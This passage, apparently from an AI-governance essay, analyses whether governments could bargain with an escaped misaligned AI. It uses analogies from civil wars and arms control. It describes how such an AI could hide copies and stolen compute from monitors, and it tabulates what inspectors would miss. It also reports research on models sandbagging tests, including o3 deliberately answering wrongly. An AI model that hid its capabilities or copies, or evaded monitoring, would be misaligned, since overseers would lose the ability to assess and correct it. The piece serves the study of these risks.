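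States have made bargains like this. Chadefaux cites the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States and the Soviet Union avoided war by negotiating over the missiles themselves, and the 1987 treaty in which they gave up a whole class of missiles. He also cites France's decision to pull its troops back ten kilometres from the German border on 30 July 1914. Germany declared war on France four days later, so giving up an advantage doesn't always reassure the other side enough.

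Goldstein also recommends limiting increases in AI capabilities to reduce the risk of war. A limit that developers build in before deploying a system would be much easier to enforce than one that a government negotiated with a system already out of its control.

Mohseni studies the earlier situation, in which humans can still stop the transition to a more capable and independent AI. In his model, humans and an AI reach an agreement in the first period. Humans can then stop the transition, which preserves that agreement, or let it continue and bargain again with a stronger AI. They stop it if they expect the new agreement to leave them worse off.

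Halting can waste a large gain. Suppose that humans and the AI each get 5 under the first agreement, and a more capable AI would raise the total to 20. If the stronger AI would leave humans only 3, they halt, and the two sides keep their original 10. Both would have preferred to continue with 6 for humans and 14 for the AI. Mohseni proves that if the AI can bind itself in the first period to a share in the second, humans halt only when no later division would have made one side better off without harming the other.

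His result shows what a binding promise would be worth, but not how anyone could make one. He points out that the promise would have to bind an AI that might later outwit whatever enforced it. Its terms would reflect the two sides' bargaining power when they made it, so humans would do best to settle them early. His model also assumes that halting always works and does no damage. However, a government facing copies it couldn't find would have a much worse alternative to an agreement.

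A cap on an escaped AI would face further obstacles. Chadefaux's basic result assumes that the resources that win wars have no other value. That is roughly true of missiles, but an AI would want processors for their own sake as well as for the strength they bring. A cap would therefore deny it part of what it wants, and the state might have to offer something else in return. Chadefaux also finds that third parties and domestic politics can make these deals not worth negotiating. Even if a government agreed on a cap with an AI, another country could give the AI more machines.

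The cap would also have to account for human progress, because the AI's chance of winning depends on the relative strength of the two sides. In the ten-round example, the AI attacked because its chance was about to fall from 20% to 2%. It would have waited if its chance had stayed above about 9%. To prevent that attack, the state would have had to limit its own defences or let the AI grow enough to keep up with them.

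Few governments would agree to either. Weaker defences would leave them exposed to criminals and other states as well as to the AI, and voters would probably reject a policy of preserving a hostile system's chance of winning. A government might prefer to cap the AI, keep improving its own defences and accept some risk that the AI would attack before those defences were ready. It would also need to know whether the AI was keeping to the cap, since even a modest suspicion of hidden growth could lead the government to attack.

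## Could either side trust the other to keep a bargain?

A government that tolerates an armed group doesn't have to take the group's word for everything. Bombings and ambushes show that someone has broken a ceasefire, although not always who. Informants can report what a group is planning. Denis Donaldson, a senior official of Sinn Féin, the party linked to the Irish Republican Army (IRA), admitted in 2005 that he had spied for Britain for about twenty years. Outsiders can also count weapons or monitor a ceasefire when neither side would accept inspectors from the other.

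In 2000 and 2001 the IRA let two foreign politicians, Martti Ahtisaari of Finland and Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa, inspect some of its arms dumps. They went three times, reported that the weapons were still there, and kept the locations secret. This gave Britain some assurance without helping it seize the weapons. But the inspectors could vouch only for the dumps the IRA had shown them.

Some armed groups exaggerate their strength to inspectors. In 2007 a United Nations mission in Nepal registered Maoist fighters and monitored their weapons, which were locked in containers while the Maoists held the keys. The mission accepted about 19,600 people as fighters. In a video that surfaced in 2009, the Maoist leader told his followers that the real figure had been 7,000 to 8,000.

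### Guarantees in civil wars

In *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997), Barbara Walter compared how wars ended between 1940 and 1990. The two sides negotiated an end to 55% of wars between states but only 20% of civil wars. Civil war negotiations usually failed without a third party to enforce the settlement, but always succeeded when one agreed to do so, whatever the two sides' goals, ideology or ethnicity.

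"Always" covers fairly few cases, since so few civil wars ended in a settlement. Outsiders might also prefer to guarantee agreements that already look likely to last. Virginia Page Fortna's *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008) reduces that worry, because it found that peacekeepers tended to go to the harder cases and still made renewed war less likely.

Forceful guarantees may not be necessary, according to *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America*. In El Salvador, where the war ended in 1992, the United Nations sent observers and police, who could not have forced either army to comply. Walter's later book, *Committing to Peace*, covers every civil war fought between 1940 and 1992 and puts the finding more cautiously: the two sides rarely settle without active outside intervention.

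Her explanation is that a group that disarms can no longer protect itself or enforce the rest of the agreement. A tolerated group keeps its weapons, so it has less need of a guarantor. That need increases if the bargain caps the group's strength or if inspectors learn how to find the group.

### When inspection helps an attacker

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that the main obstacle to arms control between states is that monitoring thorough enough to show a state is complying may also reveal enough to threaten its security. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control* explains that the same information can reveal other capabilities or targets. Iraq had some reason to fear this in the 1990s. American newspapers reported in 1999 that the United States had used United Nations weapons inspections to gather intelligence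 on Saddam Hussein's security apparatus.

The two-year example shows how inspection could undo a bargain with an AI. The state has a 0.8 chance of winning a war, and the two sides divide the prize in proportion to their chances. Peace with an AI that isn't secretly growing is worth 1.6 to the state, and attacking is worth 1.5. Suppose inspectors prove that the AI isn't growing but also learn where many of its copies are, which raises the state's chance of winning to 0.95. Attacking is now worth 0.95 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.8, so the state does better by attacking, even though it knows the AI has kept its promise.

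At that division of the prize, the state would gain by attacking if an inspection raised its chance of winning by more than 5 percentage points. The AI could prevent an attack by offering the state a larger share, but it would then keep only 0.2, while fighting before the inspection would have been worth 0.3. It would therefore refuse the inspection, and a government might reasonably but wrongly take the refusal as a sign of cheating.

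States sometimes accept this risk. Vaynman's 2026 book finds that uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make agreements possible. Rivals that previously relied on informal understandings then tend to choose light monitoring, while those that expect deception take a calculated risk on intensive verification. A government would almost certainly expect deception from a misaligned AI, so it would probably want intensive verification, which would also expose the AI most.

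### What an AI would leave for others to see

A government might need to check an AI's attacks, copies, computing power, capability and intent to know whether the AI was keeping a bargain. Some of these are much easier for outsiders to observe than others.

| What the government checks | What outsiders might see | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Damage to networks and services | Who caused it, and break-ins the AI has not yet used |
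| Computing power | Electricity use, chip purchases, server bills | Processing time stolen in small amounts from many owners |
| Number of copies | Programs starting on new machines, unexpected connections | Copies in storage that are not running |
| Capability | Test results and what the AI does openly | Anything it chooses not to show |
| Intent | Almost nothing directly | Plans it has not begun to carry out |

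Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues interviewed 14 experts for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) about whether outsiders could detect an AI operating beyond human control. They identified twelve kinds of trace and rated each for feasibility and value. Signs that a system was copying itself across servers would be very valuable, but outsiders have little chance of seeing such signs unless regulators give them access to private data. Round-the-clock activity is a weak clue because it is easy to imitate.

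Bollinger and colleagues have most confidence in monitoring traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most advanced models. This would work well for an agent that rents access to a model from one of those companies. It would work much less well for an escaped AI with its own copy of the model, and the researchers acknowledge that outsiders see less as systems move onto local machines. Nobody has tested their methods on a confirmed case of lost control, because there hasn't been one.

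A bargain is easier to check if it limits things that leave traces. A promise not to attack hospitals is fairly easy to monitor, but a promise not to become more capable is very hard to monitor. The second promise may matter more, though, because the AI's capabilities determine what it could do if it broke the first.

### Judging an AI's strength

Goldstein gives other reasons, besides the lack of earlier wars with AI, for thinking that people would misjudge their chances in one. People can't work out an AI's chance of winning from its score on a multiple-choice test. A war fought over networks and information might look little like past ones, and an AI could make decisions far faster than any human commander. AI systems also sometimes behave unexpectedly outside the conditions in which people trained and tested them.

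Goldstein recognises that being unsure about the odds doesn't by itself cause a war. Two sides that are equally unsure can still agree on a fair division. He expects disagreement because humans and AI may analyse evidence differently, and because many people may assume that AI will always be docile. A government that assumed it would win might see no reason to bargain.

Each side also has reason to bluff. Before a bargain, an AI might exaggerate the damage it could do to get better terms, as Nepal's Maoists exaggerated their numbers. Afterwards, it might hide any growth that could provoke a preventive attack.

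Mohseni shows that an AI can have reason to hide its strength even if its goals are good. In his model, humans test an AI before deciding whether to stop it, and would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable. Let V be the value the AI puts on continuing and η the chance that the test exposes concealment. A highly capable AI hides its ability if doing so costs it less than

(1 − η)V.

If being allowed to continue is worth 100 to the AI and hiding its ability lowers its payoff by 5, it will hide unless the test catches concealment at least 95% of the time. Below that rate, all highly capable AIs look weak, so humans learn nothing about capability from the test. Even discovering that an AI had hidden its ability wouldn't show that it was misaligned. The result holds only if highly capable AIs are fairly rare, since otherwise humans might stop even those that looked weak.

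The result also depends on what alignment means. An AI that cared about people but wanted to keep running would hide its ability, unless it put more weight on people's right to stop it. A government couldn't assume that a misaligned AI would respect that right. A rule of attacking any AI above a certain level of ability would also give the AI a strong reason to score below that level in tests. Mohseni therefore advises against basing the decision to stop an AI on capability alone.

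Researchers have seen AI models do parts of this. Joe Needham and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that leading models could tell tests from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people. The same year, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, described a case close to Mohseni's model. In an artificial scenario, OpenAI's o3 learned that its developer would not release a model that did too well on a chemistry test, and it deliberately got some answers wrong.

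An AI's hidden abilities can be hard to detect. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere trained some models to underperform, and a separate team could not reliably identify them. Further training on correct answers did bring out the hidden abilities, but that requires having the model in one's possession. A government could retrain a captured copy of an escaped AI, but not one it was talking to over the internet.

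Researchers set up all of these situations, and the models are now more than a year old. None of the results shows that an AI has hidden its ability in order to escape or win a bargain. But they do mean that a low test score is weak evidence of low ability.

### Opening the code

An AI might be able to make a kind of promise that a rebel commander cannot, by letting others inspect the program that makes its decisions. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in *Program Equilibrium* (2004) how this could work in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side lets a program decide for it, and each program can read the other before deciding. A program could then leave the other side alone if the two texts are identical and attack otherwise.

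In Salib and Goldstein's game, two players who both used this program would get 3,000 each. A player who submitted a different program would face an attack and get at most 1,000, so neither would gain by switching. The promise works even if the two sides meet only once, because each can see in advance how the other will respond.

Humans cannot hand over a program that determines what their government will do. Modern AI systems are also much harder to read than Tennenholtz's program. A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can yet read those numbers and reliably tell whether the model will keep a promise. An inspection would have to establish several things:

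- The model on display is the one making the decisions. The AI's instructions, memory and tools would also matter, because the same model can behave differently with different ones.
- It would keep the bargain even when breaking it would pay. Inspectors would find it hard to stage such a situation convincingly if the model could recognise tests.
- It could not retrain or replace itself afterwards.
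- All the other copies are the same, and the inspectors know about all of them.

The last of these may be the hardest to establish. Inspectors can easily check that two files are identical, but an AI could show them one copy while running a different one on a machine they have never seen. Random checks work well only if inspectors have a complete list of the machines. If 10 of an AI's 1,000 machines broke the rules and inspectors checked 100 at random, they would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one of them. If those 10 machines were missing from the list, the chance would be zero. The inspectors of the IRA's arms dumps had the same problem with dumps they didn't know about.

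Opening its weights to a government could also be very dangerous for the AI. The government could run its own copy, look for flaws shared by all copies, and test which offers the AI would accept, so the AI might lose its bargaining position before the talks were over. The AI might prefer to show its weights only to an outsider, who would report whether the weights met agreed conditions and then destroy the file. The government would have to trust the outsider's judgement, and the AI would have to trust that nobody had kept a copy.

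An AI could instead try to bind itself. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), which is mainly about agreements between countries and between individuals, suggests that each country could build AI systems that would damage its own assets if it broke a deal. An escaped AI might similarly put its machines under a program that would shut them down if the AI went over a limit. But as Forethought recognises, the other side would have to check that the mechanism worked as described, so the problem of inspection would remain.

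An AI that could make binding promises could also make binding threats. In the one-prize example, the AI would accept as little as 0.1, and the state would give up as much as 0.3 to avoid a fight. If the AI could prove that it had made itself unable to accept less than 0.29, the state would do better to give up that much than to fight. A government might therefore want the AI to be able to bind itself to peace, but not to a bargaining position.

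### Would an AI believe a human promise?

Armed groups have good reason to doubt that governments will keep a bargain. In 1985, during peace talks with the Colombian government, the FARC guerrillas helped found a political party, the Patriotic Union. Paramilitaries and state agents killed thousands of its members over the following years. In 2023 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held Colombia responsible.

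An AI has further reasons to doubt that humans would keep a bargain. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris, treats the weakness of human promises as the main obstacle to deals with misaligned AIs. An AI cannot own property or sue anyone for breach of contract. Developers can train it to believe false things, and by default it forgets a negotiation while the humans remember what it told them. If it reveals that it is misaligned, the company could retrain it and give it nothing in return.

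The proposed deals are with an AI that is still inside a company and has less than a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. It might admit that it has been sabotaging safety research, point out security flaws, or help the company detect more dangerous successors. In return, the company would donate money to a foundation meant to further the AI's interests. The AI would then have to trust the foundation's trustees more than the company. Much of the money would stay in escrow until people had better tools for judging whether the AI had kept its word.

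Delaying the AI's reward would give it a stake in humans staying in control, and so a reason to behave well in ways that nobody could check at the time. The delay would suit a patient AI better than one that wanted its reward now. People would also have to keep their promise years later, to a system they might no longer need.

A government can make up for some distrust by offering more. In the one-prize example, suppose the AI would get nothing if the state broke its promise. If the AI thought the state had a 50% chance of keeping it, the AI would need a promise of at least 0.2 instead of 0.1. If it put the chance below one in three, it would need more than 0.3, which is more than the state would give. Redwood Research points out that very generous offers may also make the AI more suspicious.

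An escaped AI could be easier to convince that a promise would be kept than one inside a company. If the government broke its promise, the AI could still retaliate, and the government would know this. The AI could also read the news to check whether an offer was public. But the government would have more to fear from it, and would get less of the useful work that makes a company's deals attractive.

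Deals that both sides can complete quickly avoid some of these problems. A company can check a security flaw as soon as an AI reports it, and compensate the AI at once in a form the company can't easily take back. Neither side then has to trust the other for long. Tolerance can't be completed quickly, because the government wants restraint in return, which has to continue indefinitely and which nobody can fully verify on any particular day.

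The two sides could renew the bargain every month, with the AI keeping its machines only if it had stayed within its limits. Frequent renewal would limit how much either side could lose from a single broken promise, unless one month's growth could give the AI a decisive advantage. Forethought also warns that as an agreement nears expiry, both sides may race to strengthen their positions before renegotiating.

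One experiment gives a little evidence about how today's kind of AI responds to offers. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes how Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic gave the model Claude 3 Opus the chance to object to tasks it didn't want to do, instead of deceiving the experimenters. In some versions they also offered up to $4,000 for causes it chose. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers did donate $4,000. But offering money made no more difference than letting Claude take its objection directly to Fish, who works on model welfare at Anthropic. The model is now old, and it was not using control of something like a payments network to bargain.

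Such offers can also create bad incentives. Transformer points out that an AI paid for evidence of its past scheming might scheme so that it has evidence to sell.

Developers would make their future offers more credible by keeping their promises, but they also routinely deceive AIs in safety tests. Lukas Finnveden, Mia Taylor and Max Dalton have proposed that companies attach an "honest" tag to genuine offers and compensate AIs they have deceived for testing. The tag would lose its value the first time anyone misused it. An escaped AI would also have to consider that a company's promise of honesty usually wouldn't bind the police, the army or another country's government.

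### Who could guarantee the bargain?

A guarantor would have to be able to detect violations and punish them, whether the AI or the government committed them. A foundation can hold money for an AI, but it can't stop an army from destroying the AI's machines. Courts could protect an AI only if it had legal rights and the government obeyed them. Another country could host the AI's servers and threaten to retaliate against anyone who attacked them, but it might then use the AI for its own purposes.

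The guarantor might need to do very little if the AI agreed to run in one known building, ideally in a neutral country. Inspectors could measure the electricity going in to estimate the most computing the AI could do there, without reading its files. This would resemble the watched containers in Nepal. But it would also make the AI easier to destroy, which would give it a reason to keep hidden copies elsewhere that the electricity meter wouldn't detect.

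Forethought considers whether two powers could keep a bargain without a guarantor by gaining power at the same pace and retaliating against small violations. This would work only if each could see the other's strength, no single violation could be decisive, and both cared enough about the future. Cold War arms treaties met the first condition partly because satellites could photograph missile silos, but there is no comparable way to count the copies of an AI.

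Forethought also suggests that rival powers could jointly build an enforcer run by AI. An enforcer strong enough to punish a great power would normally be tempting to capture, but the two sides might design this one to resist tampering and be easy to verify. However, people would still be relying on how much the enforcer cared about them, as Mohseni points out about an AI that enforces the law. He recommends choosing monitors from outside the population of AIs they monitor.

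If another AI acted as guarantor, people would have to trust that AI, but this could be easier than trusting the misaligned one. A monitoring system that people built for one narrow task and ran on machines they controlled would be easier to test than an escaped system whose copies they couldn't find. It might only have to count processors or recognise known attack methods. It would be harder to trust if it also had to outwit the AI it was watching, because it would need many of the same abilities.

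A guarantor would also have to protect the AI from people, and a narrow monitoring system could do little to protect it. The system could publish a report that the AI had kept its promises, which might embarrass a government planning an attack. But to stop the attack, the system would need power over the government. Few governments would give that power to another state, and even fewer would give it to an AI.
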